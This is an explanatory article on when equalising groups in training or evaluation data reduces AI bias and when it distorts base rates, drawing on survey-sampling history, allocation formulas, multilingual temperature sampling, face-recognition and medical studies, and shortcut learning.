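# Balanced or Proportionate Data: When Equalising Groups Reduces Bias in AI and When It Distorts

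## What do "balanced" and "representative" data mean?

Balancing is a common way to try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less biased. Developers or testers pick an attribute, such as sex, race or the result of a medical test, and make each of its values equally frequent in the data or in the system's output. The alternative is to keep each value as frequent as it is in the real population. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about what makes a sample "representative", and both the term and the dispute have passed into machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples.

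### A town and two samples

In a hypothetical town, 90% of residents belong to group A and 10% to group B. A chronic illness affects 10% of A and 30% of B, so 12% of the town has it (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). A researcher who does not know these rates can examine only 100 people, and could pick 90 from A and 10 from B, or 50 from each.

The 90/10 sample can be used without adjustment to estimate the town's overall illness rate. On average, it contains 9 ill people from A and 3 from B, which gives the correct rate of 12%. The 50/50 sample contains on average 5 ill people from A and 15 from B, which gives 20% and overstates the town's rate.

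Suppose the researcher instead wants to know whether B suffers more than A. The standard error of the gap between the groups, meaning the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about 15 percentage points with the 90/10 sample and about 8 with the 50/50 one. The true gap is 20 points, but with only ten people from B in the 90/10 sample, the researcher will often be unable to distinguish it from chance.

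The 50/50 sample can also yield the town's overall rate if the researcher knows the town's composition. Counting each person from A 1.8 times and each person from B 0.2 times brings the number of ill people back to 9 from A and 3 from B. The resulting estimate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 3.9 points instead of 3.2.

The target population is the people or cases about which someone wants to draw conclusions or make decisions. It has to be named first, because a sample can only be judged against it. Bit by Bit's *Representation* uses the example of the *Literary Digest*, a magazine that tried to forecast the 1936 US presidential election. Its target population was that year's voters, but its list of 10 million names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Even with 2.4 million replies, the magazine wrongly forecast a win for Alf Landon with 57%; Franklin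 Roosevelt won with 62%, according to the figures in Zhao (2020), *Sample representation in the social sciences*. Zhao adds that historians dispute whether the list or the missing replies caused the error.

The base rate, or prevalence, of a group or outcome is its frequency in the target population, such as 10% for group B or 12% for the illness. In proportionate data, each value of a chosen attribute appears at its base rate, as in the 90/10 sample. In balanced data, each value appears equally often, whatever the base rates, as in the 50/50 sample. A 70/30 sample from the same population is neither proportionate nor balanced.

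Coverage is the extent to which data include enough of every kind of case, regardless of proportions. It depends on counts, so a proportionate sample of 1,000 residents, with 100 people from B, covers B better than a balanced sample of 100. (Survey researchers also speak of "coverage error", which in Bit by Bit means a mismatch between the target population and the list from which the sample comes.)

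### One word for both ideas

Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, proposed in 1895 that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes the survey behind the proposal, in which enumerators filled in about 80,000 forms using what Kiaer called the Representative Method. Kiaer wanted the sample to be a miniature of Norway, with towns, industries, and rich and poor houses in their correct proportions. But he sampled at unequal rates, taking 1 adult in 16 in the capital and up to 1 in 3 in the smallest towns, because the few small towns in the survey had to represent many others.

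Zhao finds two ideas of a good sample in Kiaer's work: that it comes from a rational procedure which leaves no room for personal preference, and that it resembles the population. A sample can meet the first standard without meeting the second, since a random draw of 100 residents may by chance include only three from B. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman favoured procedure. According to Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, he applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling rather than to the sample. In the theory that grew from his work, the statistician must know each person's chance of selection and be able to correct for it. By that standard, a randomly drawn 50/50 sample with the right weights comes from a representative method, although it does not resemble the town.

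In survey theory, a "balanced" sample matches the population on known characteristics. Zhao uses the word this way, as does the history in *Sample survey theory and methods*. Machine learning researchers usually use it to mean equal frequencies, which is close to the opposite.

Between 1979 and 1980 William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what writers meant by "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the earliest of them:

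- praise for the data with nothing to back it up
- the absence of selective forces
- a miniature of the population
- a typical or ideal case
- coverage of the population's variety
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later

In *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009) counted nine meanings of "representative" in Kruskal and Mosteller's 1979 papers. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, reports that there is still no consensus on a formal definition.

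The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), answering a reader on his blog, doubted that a formal definition of a representative sample exists. He suggested that a sample is representative if it is useful for representing the population, so whether it qualifies depends on its use. A sampling specialist objected in the comments that the term is worse than vague, because some designs with deliberately unequal allocation give more precise estimates than a proportionate one, and it would be odd to call them unrepresentative. Gelman replied that a sample can be both unrepresentative and useful, and that the word still names a goal of much survey work. The objection seems stronger when a decision depends on the word, because a reader cannot tell from "representative" alone whether to expect a 90/10 or a 50/50 split between groups.

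Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce the tangle to a contrast that matters most for AI: a sample can mirror the target population's distribution, or it can cover the population's variety. Each idea has its own measurements. For mirroring, one can take the distance between the sample's make-up and the population's, which is how Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, define representativeness. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measures of diversity such as Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is each group's share of the sample. In the town, the 90/10 sample has a distance of 0 and an entropy of 0.33, while the 50/50 sample is 40 percentage points off in B's share and has the highest possible entropy for two groups, 0.69. So the two measures rank the samples in opposite order. Entropy is also an imperfect stand-in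 for coverage, since it ignores size: five people from each group would score 0.69 as well. (In their own experiment with US census data, each kind of sample did better at a different task.)

Writers on machine learning use "representative" to mean both proportionate and equal. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls a sample representative if it has the population's key characteristics in similar proportion. Chasalow and Levy point to Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who coined "user-representative sets" for data with *equal* representation of each subgroup of users. "Representation bias" can likewise mean that a sample departs from the true proportions, or that a small group gets worse results even though its proportion is right, and correcting one of these problems may cause the other.

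To see which idea prevails in practice, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the papers that introduced new datasets at two large AI conferences in 2021, NeurIPS and ICCV.

| Conference | Dataset papers | Appealed to coverage | Appealed to a miniature of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (datasets track) | 108 | 66 (61%) | 15 (14%) |
| ICCV 2021 | 32 | 27 (84%) | 10 (31%) |

The percentages overlap because a paper could appeal to both. Many of the papers that appealed to coverage claimed only that their data were diverse, not that they were balanced. Still, the papers clearly favoured coverage. One of the exceptions was a collection of animal photographs in which rare families were left rare because they are rare in the wild. By contrast, SynthBio, a set of invented biographies, is deliberately more even in gender and nationality than the real biographies it was based on.

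### What people balance, and where

Balancing can apply to groups, outcomes, or both together, and the choice matters more than it seems to. Here is how 1,000 people from the town would divide under each scheme.

| Scheme | A, ill | A, healthy | B, ill | B, healthy | Share in B | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 90 | 810 | 30 | 70 | 10% | 12% |
| Group balancing | 50 | 450 | 150 | 350 | 50% | 20% |
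| Class balancing | 375 | 460 | 125 | 40 | 16.5% | 50% |
| Joint balancing, equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Joint balancing, original totals | 108 | 792 | 12 | 88 | 10% | 12% |

Group balancing makes A and B equally frequent, which also raises the illness rate from 12% to 20%. Class balancing makes the outcomes equally frequent ("class" is the machine learning term for an outcome to be predicted). It leaves the groups unequal, and three quarters of the people from B in the data are now ill. Joint balancing makes group and outcome statistically independent, so a person's group gives a model no information about whether the person is ill. Equal cells achieve this. The last row also achieves it, but keeps the town's 12% illness rate and B's 10% share of the population, changing only how the illness is distributed across the groups.

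Every scheme in the table applies only to the attributes someone chose. A sample with equal numbers of A and B may still be uneven by age, and each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to even out the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers found that they could balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing more left some categories with too few pictures.

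Most balancing uses one of four methods. Undersampling discards examples from the larger group. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, it keeps 100 from each. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group, so each of the 100 people in B appears nine times, which adds weight but no new information. Synthetic examples are artificial cases that a program generates for the smaller group. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged but counts some examples more than others. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes resampling as the substitute for reweighting when a learning algorithm cannot use weights directly.

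The effect of balancing also depends on whether it is applied to training data, evaluation data or outputs. A model learns from training data. Evaluation data are used to measure its performance, and changing their mix changes the score without changing the model. If a model is right about 95% of people in A and 75% of people in B, its accuracy is 93% on a proportionate test and 85% on a balanced one. The mix of outputs is a separate choice. When a user asks an image generator for 100 residents of the town, its makers must decide whether to aim for about 10 people from B, aim for about 50, or leave the choice to the user, and the mix of the training pictures does not settle which is right.

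### Measures of success

Whether balancing has helped depends on the measure. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 200 residents a 10% risk of illness, about 20 of them turn out to be ill. Ranking ability is how well the model scores ill people above healthy ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random ill person outscores a random healthy one. With an AUC of 0.8, the ill person has the higher score in about 80 of 100 such pairs. A model can keep its ranking and lose its calibration. If an engineer doubles every predicted risk in a calibrated model whose risks are all below 50%, the order of the residents stays the same, but only about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill.

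Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often. For the model that is correct for 95% of A and 75% of B, worst-group accuracy is 75%.

Two further measures compare groups. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. If the model flags 12% of A as ill, it must also flag 12% of B. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. For example, the model might flag 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy in each group. In the town, a model with those rates would flag 12.5% of A and 27.5% of B, because a larger share of B is ill, so it would fail demographic parity. Even a perfect model would flag 10% of A and 30% of B, satisfying equalized odds but failing demographic parity.

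### Why equal shares became the default

The case for balancing began with failures. Borza and colleagues describe one from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 and gave doctors a widely used formula for heart disease risk. Its original participants were nearly all white, and the formula proved inaccurate for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse participants, the predictions became about equally good across racial groups.

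Proportionate sampling does not rule out such failures. In an example from Shahbazi and colleagues, 5% of a medical dataset's target population is pregnant, so even a perfect sample gives a model few pregnant people to learn from. Equal shares seem the natural remedy, and they are easier to check. Anyone can do so by counting the dataset, whereas checking proportionate shares requires knowledge of the target population. Borza and colleagues note that when this knowledge is missing, sampling groups equally is an efficient way to assess disparities between them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add that coverage appeals intuitively to people who care about inclusion and equality.

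But the Framingham and pregnancy examples are arguments for having enough cases, and a 50/50 split is only one way to get them. Borza and colleagues point out that the evidence of poor performance on small groups does not establish what level of representation is best, and that equalising the groups does not necessarily make a model fairer. The question is when equal frequencies improve an AI system in a way that more data at the natural proportions would not, and when they introduce a false base rate into a result that depends on the true one.

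## How should training examples be divided between groups?

Suppose a developer can obtain 1,000 medical records from the town and wants a model that predicts who has the illness. A proportionate sample would have 900 records from group A and 100 from group B. This matches the town's proportions, but the model will tend to predict less accurately for group B.

Part of the trouble is that B has few records. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear model that can be applied to the town. Suppose the risk of illness rises with age at the same rate in both groups, but B starts from a higher baseline. All 1,000 records help to estimate the effect of age, but only B's 100 help to estimate B's baseline. The error from misjudging a group's baseline is proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's number of records, so it is nine times as large for B as for A,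 which has 900.

The remaining problem is that a simple model has to compromise between the groups. If age raises the risk steeply in A and gently in B, a model that can learn only one slope will learn the one with the lowest average error. Group A supplies nine tenths of that average, so the slope will fit A better than B. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) solved a problem of this kind mathematically, for a linear classifier and two groups with different correct rules. The accuracy gap was widest where the rules differed most and the group sizes were most unequal.

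Collecting more data at the natural proportions solves only one of these problems. A sample ten times as large would hold 1,000 records from B, which is plenty for estimating a baseline. The compromise between the two groups' rules would remain, because A would still outnumber B nine to one. Removing it requires giving B more weight or using a model flexible enough to learn both rules.

### The best division under a simple error model

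Rolf and colleagues put the effect of counts into a formula. They assume that the error on group *g* is roughly

σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

where:

- n_g is the number of training examples from group *g*, and n is the number from all groups together
- σ_g² is the size of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce
- p is the speed at which they reduce it (with p = 1, doubling n_g halves this part)
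- τ_g² and q are the size and speed for the part of the error that examples from any group reduce
- δ_g is the error that remains however much data the developer collects

If the developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero because other groups' data contribute nothing. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model reflects this, σ is zero and the division between groups does not matter.

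The average error for the population weights each group's error by its base rate, γ_g. With the total n fixed, the division between groups affects only the σ term. Moving an example from A to B lowers the average as long as B's weighted error falls by more than A's rises. At the best division the two changes are equal, which happens when γ_g · σ_g² · n_g^(−(p+1)) is the same for every group. Solving for n_g gives the result of Rolf and colleagues: each group's share of the training data should be proportional to

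(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

In the town, γ is 0.1 for B and 0.9 for A. If σ is the same for both groups and p = 1, the shares are proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, or 0.316 and 0.949, so B should supply 25% of the examples. The table gives the errors for 1,000 records when σ² = 10 and omits terms that the division does not affect.

| Share from B | Records from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Average for the town |
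|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportionate) | 900 and 100 | 1.1 points | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 25% (lowest average) | 750 and 250 | 1.3 points | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% (balanced) | 500 and 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Proportionate and balanced data give the same average error, and a division between them gives a lower one. The average changes much less than B's error, which falls by four fifths from the first row to the last. To reduce B's error to 4 points with proportionate sampling, the developer would need 2,500 records instead of 1,000.

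The best share for B, 25%, depends on the assumptions. If p = 0.5, so that error falls more slowly as examples are added, the best share drops to 19%. Average error is then only 3% above the minimum with proportionate data, compared with 15% above it with balanced data. The best share also depends on how difficult each group is. With p = 1, balanced data minimise the average error if B's σ² is nine times A's, and proportionate data minimise it if B's σ² is one ninth of A's.

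With equal σ, the formula never gives a group less than its base rate if that rate is below an equal share. Larger groups do not always lose, however. Rolf and colleagues give the example of four groups with base rates of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%. For p = 1 the best shares are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%, so the second-largest group also gains. (Survey designers have worked on a related allocation problem since at least 1934.)

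A developer may care more about the worst-off group than about the average. If the groups are equally hard to learn, meaning that σ, τ and δ are the same for both, the group with fewer examples always has the larger error. A 50/50 split therefore keeps the worst-off group's error as low as possible, whatever the base rates.

Equal difficulty is a strong condition. If B's σ² is twice A's and p = 1, the errors are equal only when B supplies two thirds of the examples. If B has a higher δ, perhaps because its records contain more mistakes, the errors may stay unequal under any reasonable division.

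Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also find that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy, because in their model a group whose members vary more needs more examples. A sufficiently uniform group can have the higher accuracy even with only 10% of the data. They also find that training a separate model for each group tends to hurt the smaller group when the two groups follow similar rules, because its model can no longer learn from the larger group's examples.

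### The same compromise between languages

Developers of multilingual language models work with groups of much more unequal size. In the web text that *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used for eleven languages in Southeast Asia, English would make up 94.3% of a proportionate sample. Equal shares would overcorrect, because a model would have to train repeatedly on the little text available in some languages.

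The usual way to divide training examples between languages is temperature sampling. Each language's share of the examples is proportional to γ^s, where γ is its share of the available text and s is between 0 and 1. The temperature is 1/s. Setting s to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 gives every language an equal share. If two languages make up 90% and 10% of the text, s = 0.3 raises the smaller one's share to 34%.

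Temperature sampling is the allocation formula with equal σ and s = 1/(p+1). An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to p = 1, and 0.3 to a p of about 2.3, which would mean that error falls faster than the inverse square of the number of examples. That seems implausibly fast, so an exponent of 0.3 makes more sense as a deliberate favour to small languages than as a way to minimise average error. The meaning of γ also differs, because in temperature sampling it is normally a language's share of the collected text, which may be far from its share of the people who will use the model.

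*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses an exponent of 0.3, with the sampling method of two earlier models, XLM and XLM-R. English then makes up 19.38% of the training mix with 12 languages and 5.68% with 200. *mmBERT* (2025) lowered the exponent during training, from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3, while expanding the mix to 1,833 languages. It added the smallest languages last, which avoided many passes over the same scarce text.

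Boosting small languages can make a model worse at large ones, as *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When the developers lowered s from about 0.7 to 0.3, perplexity fell from 3.55 to 3.22 for a small language but rose from 7.47 to 8.42 for a large one. They cared more about the large languages and decided against boosting the small ones.

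Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, ran a larger comparison, training models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). English always made up 40% of the data, and the rest was divided among 25 to 400 other languages. With the natural proportions, the English benchmark score was 50.1% with 25 languages and 49.6% with 400. With temperature sampling at an exponent of 0.3, the scores were 43.2% and 42.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to English benefiting from related languages such as German and French, which temperature sampling cuts back. This may not fully explain it, because with 25 languages the two models predicted English text almost equally well.

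Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a language's share of the training data matters separately from its amount of text. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, error on the other languages stayed about level until English reached 40% of the mix, and then rose. When the researchers instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, English could grow to 60% without harming them. This suggests the harm came from having less text in the other languages rather than from their smaller share. The researchers therefore recommend collecting and cleaning text in small languages before working on balance. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

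### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested their ideas on photographs, skin images, book reviews, online courses and census records.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Base rate of the first group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing pictured moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10% | 10,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | 43% | 4,092 |
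| Goodreads | A reviewer's rating of a book | History, fantasy | 38% | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less, more | 16% | 3,897 |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women, men | 50% | 10,771 |

The experiments on each dataset kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the mix from one group only to the other group only. Average error hardly changed over a wide middle range and rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of CIFAR-4, or when older patients made up less than 20% of ISIC. Errors for each group could still change considerably within that middle range, so a developer can often help the worse-off group with little increase in average error.

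The researchers also checked whether a better training method could make up for a poor mix of groups. One method they tested was importance weighting, the kind of reweighting that recovers the town's illness rate from a 50/50 sample. Each example counts γ/α times, where γ is its group's share of the population and α is its group's share of the data. If B is 10% of the population but 1% of the data, each of its examples counts ten times, so a few examples can greatly affect the result. Importance weighting made little difference on Mooc and Adult and increased the error on Goodreads.

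Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. The researchers tried it only on the two image datasets, where it reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent, but neither helped as much as choosing a good mix of training examples.

The error formula followed the broad trends but was less accurate in detail. The allocation result assumes that p is the same for every group, but the fitted values often differed between groups and ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. If σ and p were equal across groups, values of p this low would mean that average error was lowest at an allocation closer to proportionate than the 25% in the worked example.

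Rolf and colleagues tested whether a developer could estimate the best mix from a small pilot, using 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre. They fitted the formula, chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre, and drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. Averaged over ten trials, this mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either proportionate or balanced data, without raising the overall error.

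The recommendations varied widely across the ten pilots, however. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%, and for 40,000 reviews it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Average error changes little with the split, which limits the harm of a bad recommendation for the population as a whole, but not for a genre left with almost no reviews. The researchers advise treating such estimates as one signal among many.

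They also found that extra data did harm in one case, which the formula does not allow for. SONIC, one of the studies in the ISIC collection, contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Predicting incomes in California and beyond

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared proportionate data with data chosen for coverage, using records of 195,665 Californians from a 2018 census survey. They trained linear regression models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine characteristics, including age, education, working hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of these people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest.

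The proportionate sample matched California's mix of age, sex and race. A density-based sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, giving each person a higher chance of selection the further they were from the most similar others in the data. A third sample used a determinantal point process, a method that favours sets of people who differ from one another. The second and third methods did not aim for equal group sizes, so the experiment does not directly test group balancing.

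| Training data | Mean squared error | Demographic disparity | Equalized odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data (156,532 people) | 0.7912 | 0.229 | 0.0016 |
| Proportionate sample | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 0.0017 |
| Density-based sample | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 0.0010 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.7989 | 0.214 | 0.0015 |

The proportionate sample did almost as well as a dataset five times its size. The density-based sample had a 5% higher error on Californians but lower disparities between White people (62.2% of the California data) and Native Americans (0.9%). Demographic disparity is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of predicted income for everyone and the one for a single group. A value of 0.24 means that, at some income level, the share of the group predicted to earn less differs from the share of everyone by 24 percentage points.

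Predictions can become less dependent on race, which lowers the disparity, without becoming more accurate for the smaller group. Part of the disparity may also reflect real differences in income. A more even racial mix does not explain the lower disparities. The determinantal sample was the most racially diverse of the three by Shannon entropy (1.94, against 1.82 for the density-based sample and 1.18 for the proportionate one), but its demographic disparity was close to that of the full data.

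Coverage had a clearer advantage outside California. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, and the density-based model had the lower error in 41 of these 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. When the models predicted only whether income exceeded $50,000, it did better in 43. Models trained on Massachusetts also showed the trade-off, in which proportionate data worked better for the population they came from and broad coverage worked better for populations with a different make-up.

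Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard caution that coverage methods help a marginalised group only if its members look unusual in the data. They cite work on image collections in which sampling for visual diversity did not reliably improve the representation of women, because pictures of women and men can look similar.

### When equal numbers leave a gap

The clearest evidence that no group should be left out of training data comes from face recognition. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), a model trained on equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups was 92.92% accurate at judging whether two photographs of African faces showed the same person. Accuracy fell to 80.25% when the training data included no African faces.

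But equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a dataset of 28,000 people, split equally between the same four groups. It was right for 96.67% of Caucasian pairs, 94.88% of Indian pairs, 94.22% of Asian pairs and 93.38% of African pairs. The error rate for African pairs was 1.99 times the rate for Caucasian pairs.

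Neto and colleagues suspect that equal headcounts can still provide unequal information, because a single label per person doesn't show how typical each face is of its group. They scored every face for how strongly it resembled its labelled group, then removed low-scoring people from the groups with the lowest average scores. Removing 1,000 people this way gave an error ratio of 1.76, compared with 1.86 after random removal, but accuracy on African faces was 93.77% with both methods.

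Removing half the dataset by score lowered the ratio to 1.16, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points for Caucasian faces and 2.4 points for African faces compared with the full dataset. The ratio is also an unreliable measure. Randomly discarding half the people lowered it from 1.99 to 1.62, even though every group's accuracy fell and the spread between groups widened.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares three models, each trained on a different set of face photographs. The model trained on balanced data correctly recognised 72.1% of Black women as women, against 55.0% and 65.0% for the other two. But it had the lowest rates of the three for White women (78.5%, against 83.0% and 79.2%) and Black men (73.5%, against 92.5% and 75.8%), so the gap between groups narrowed partly because results for these groups were worse.

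*SynthFaces* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a face recognition model trained on demographically balanced artificial faces. Its error ratio between racial groups was the lowest on four of five benchmarks and averaged 1.10, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another artificial dataset, Vec2Face, but its overall accuracy was lower. The two datasets also differ in more than their demographic mix, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

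In some medical tasks, balancing made little difference. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes a voice-disorder detector that performed poorly for the youngest and oldest speakers. Its developers retrained it with equal numbers of ill and healthy speakers from every group, but performance did not improve significantly. They concluded that unequal illness rates in the training data were not an important cause of the problem.

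*Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) examines programs that outline structures in brain scans. Enlarging a training set from 30 people to 120, while keeping it balanced between groups, reduced a measure of bias for one structure from 0.02 to 0.01. For an older method that matches each scan to a set of reference brains, a larger and more diverse set did not guarantee fairer results.

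A model may do worse on a group for reasons other than the group's small share of the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model read X-rays best for patients aged 40 to 64 and worse for younger and older patients, who were less common in the training data. The gap may be due to having fewer of their X-rays, or their X-rays may be harder to read. Only an experiment that changes each age group's share of the training data can separate the two explanations.

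In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data for models of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They further trained existing models on 11 mixes in which the group made up 0% to 100% of the examples, keeping the total number fixed. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether this further training included only older patients or none. On skin images, accuracy for pictures from one source was almost 10% lower when the mix contained none from that source.

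The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Groups that were rare in the original data, had poor initial accuracy or had an uneven mix of outcomes did not consistently gain. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. If ill patients from groups A and B produce similar lists, and healthy patients do too, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. In the terms of Rolf and colleagues, σ is then close to zero.

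They measure the difference with the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each outcome, changing the group mix can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This guarantee is loose. In a test with handwritten digits, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that groups with larger distances were also more sensitive to the mix across their datasets.

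Alloula and colleagues then used the measure to decide what to balance when adapting two large radiology models. The distances were greatest for technical attributes, such as the angle of the X-ray, and smaller for age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the angle or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing gender or race had little effect. These models had already learned from more than a million images each, so the result is weaker evidence about groups that a model has never encountered. Coarse categories such as white and non-white may also hide differences within them.

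Other work gives further reason to doubt that the number of examples from each group is the main cause of unequal performance. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data left the gap in true positive rates mostly unchanged on several datasets. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically how this can happen. When both groups follow the same linear rule and have equally spread characteristics, an error in the shared model harms both groups equally on average, even if one supplied far fewer examples. Face recognition evidently does not meet these conditions, given the 13-point drop for African faces.

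Balancing on demographics may also target the wrong attribute. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (Cock, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) examined models that identify struggling students in a university mathematics course and a school science game. The groups with worse predictions were not always underrepresented. The researchers grouped students by how they studied or played and oversampled the rarer behaviours, which reduced bias without any demographic information.

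## When does balancing remove a misleading association?

A model can have plenty of examples from every group and still learn the wrong rule. If most photographs of polar bears show snow and most photographs of cows show grass, a model can score well by using the ground to tell the animals apart, but it will then mistake a cow in a snowy field for a bear. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It relies on a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere.

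### How a model learns a shortcut

Training reduces a model's average error, at first through features that are easy to learn. Suppose a dataset has as many bears as cows, with 95% of the bears on snow and 95% of the cows on grass. A model can then classify 95% of the photographs correctly from the ground alone. Only errors on the other 5% push the model to learn what the animals look like, and a large model can eliminate those errors by memorising the photographs.

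*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this in a simulation. One feature separated two classes reliably. A misleading feature had a correlation of only 0.8 with the class, but its larger scale made it faster to learn. Another 1,200 features were noise. The trained model used the misleading feature for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise, so it failed on new exceptions, whose noise was different.

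When the researchers discarded examples until the misleading feature no longer predicted the class, the model learned the reliable feature instead. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped early, because a model that has memorised every example makes no training errors for the weights to magnify.

### Why equal group sizes leave the link intact

Many tests of shortcuts use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much more common among women than men. A model that predicts hair colour can therefore use gender as a shortcut. The first row of the table gives the counts from Idrissi and colleagues, and the other rows show the same 162,770 photographs after reweighting.

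| Scheme | Women, blond | Women, not blond | Men, blond | Men, not blond | Blond among women | Blond among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,880 | 71,629 | 1,387 | 66,874 | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Group balancing | 19,703 | 61,682 | 1,654 | 79,731 | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Class balancing | 76,733 | 42,090 | 4,652 | 39,295 | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| Joint balancing, original totals | 14,090 | 80,419 | 10,177 | 58,084 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
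| Joint balancing, equal cells | 40,693 | 40,693 | 40,693 | 40,693 | 50% | 50% |

Group balancing multiplies the blond and non-blond counts by 0.86 for women and by 1.19 for men, so the share of each gender that is blond stays the same. Class balancing multiplies the blond counts by 3.35 and the non-blond counts by 0.59. This changes the shares, but the odds of being blond remain 15.4 times as high for a woman as for a man.

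Class balancing also makes the groups less equal here, raising the share of women from 58% to 73%. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when this happens. Write Y for the outcome and Z for the group or background, each coded 0 or 1. Balancing the classes changes the share of cases with Z = 1 by

(½ − P(Y=1)) × (P(Z=1 | Y=1) − P(Z=1 | Y=0))

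In CelebA, 14.9% of people are blond, and women make up 94.3% of the blond people and 51.7% of the rest. Balancing the dataset so that half the people are blond would raise the overall share of women by (0.5 − 0.149) × (0.943 − 0.517), or 15 percentage points.

Joint balancing does break the link. Schrouff and colleagues define it by giving each example the weight

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination would have if outcome and group were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. If hair colour and gender were independent, blond men would make up 0.149 × 0.419 = 6.25% of the photographs. They make up only 0.85%, so each blond man counts 7.3 times, while each blond woman counts 0.62 times. The weights leave the totals for each gender and each hair colour unchanged.

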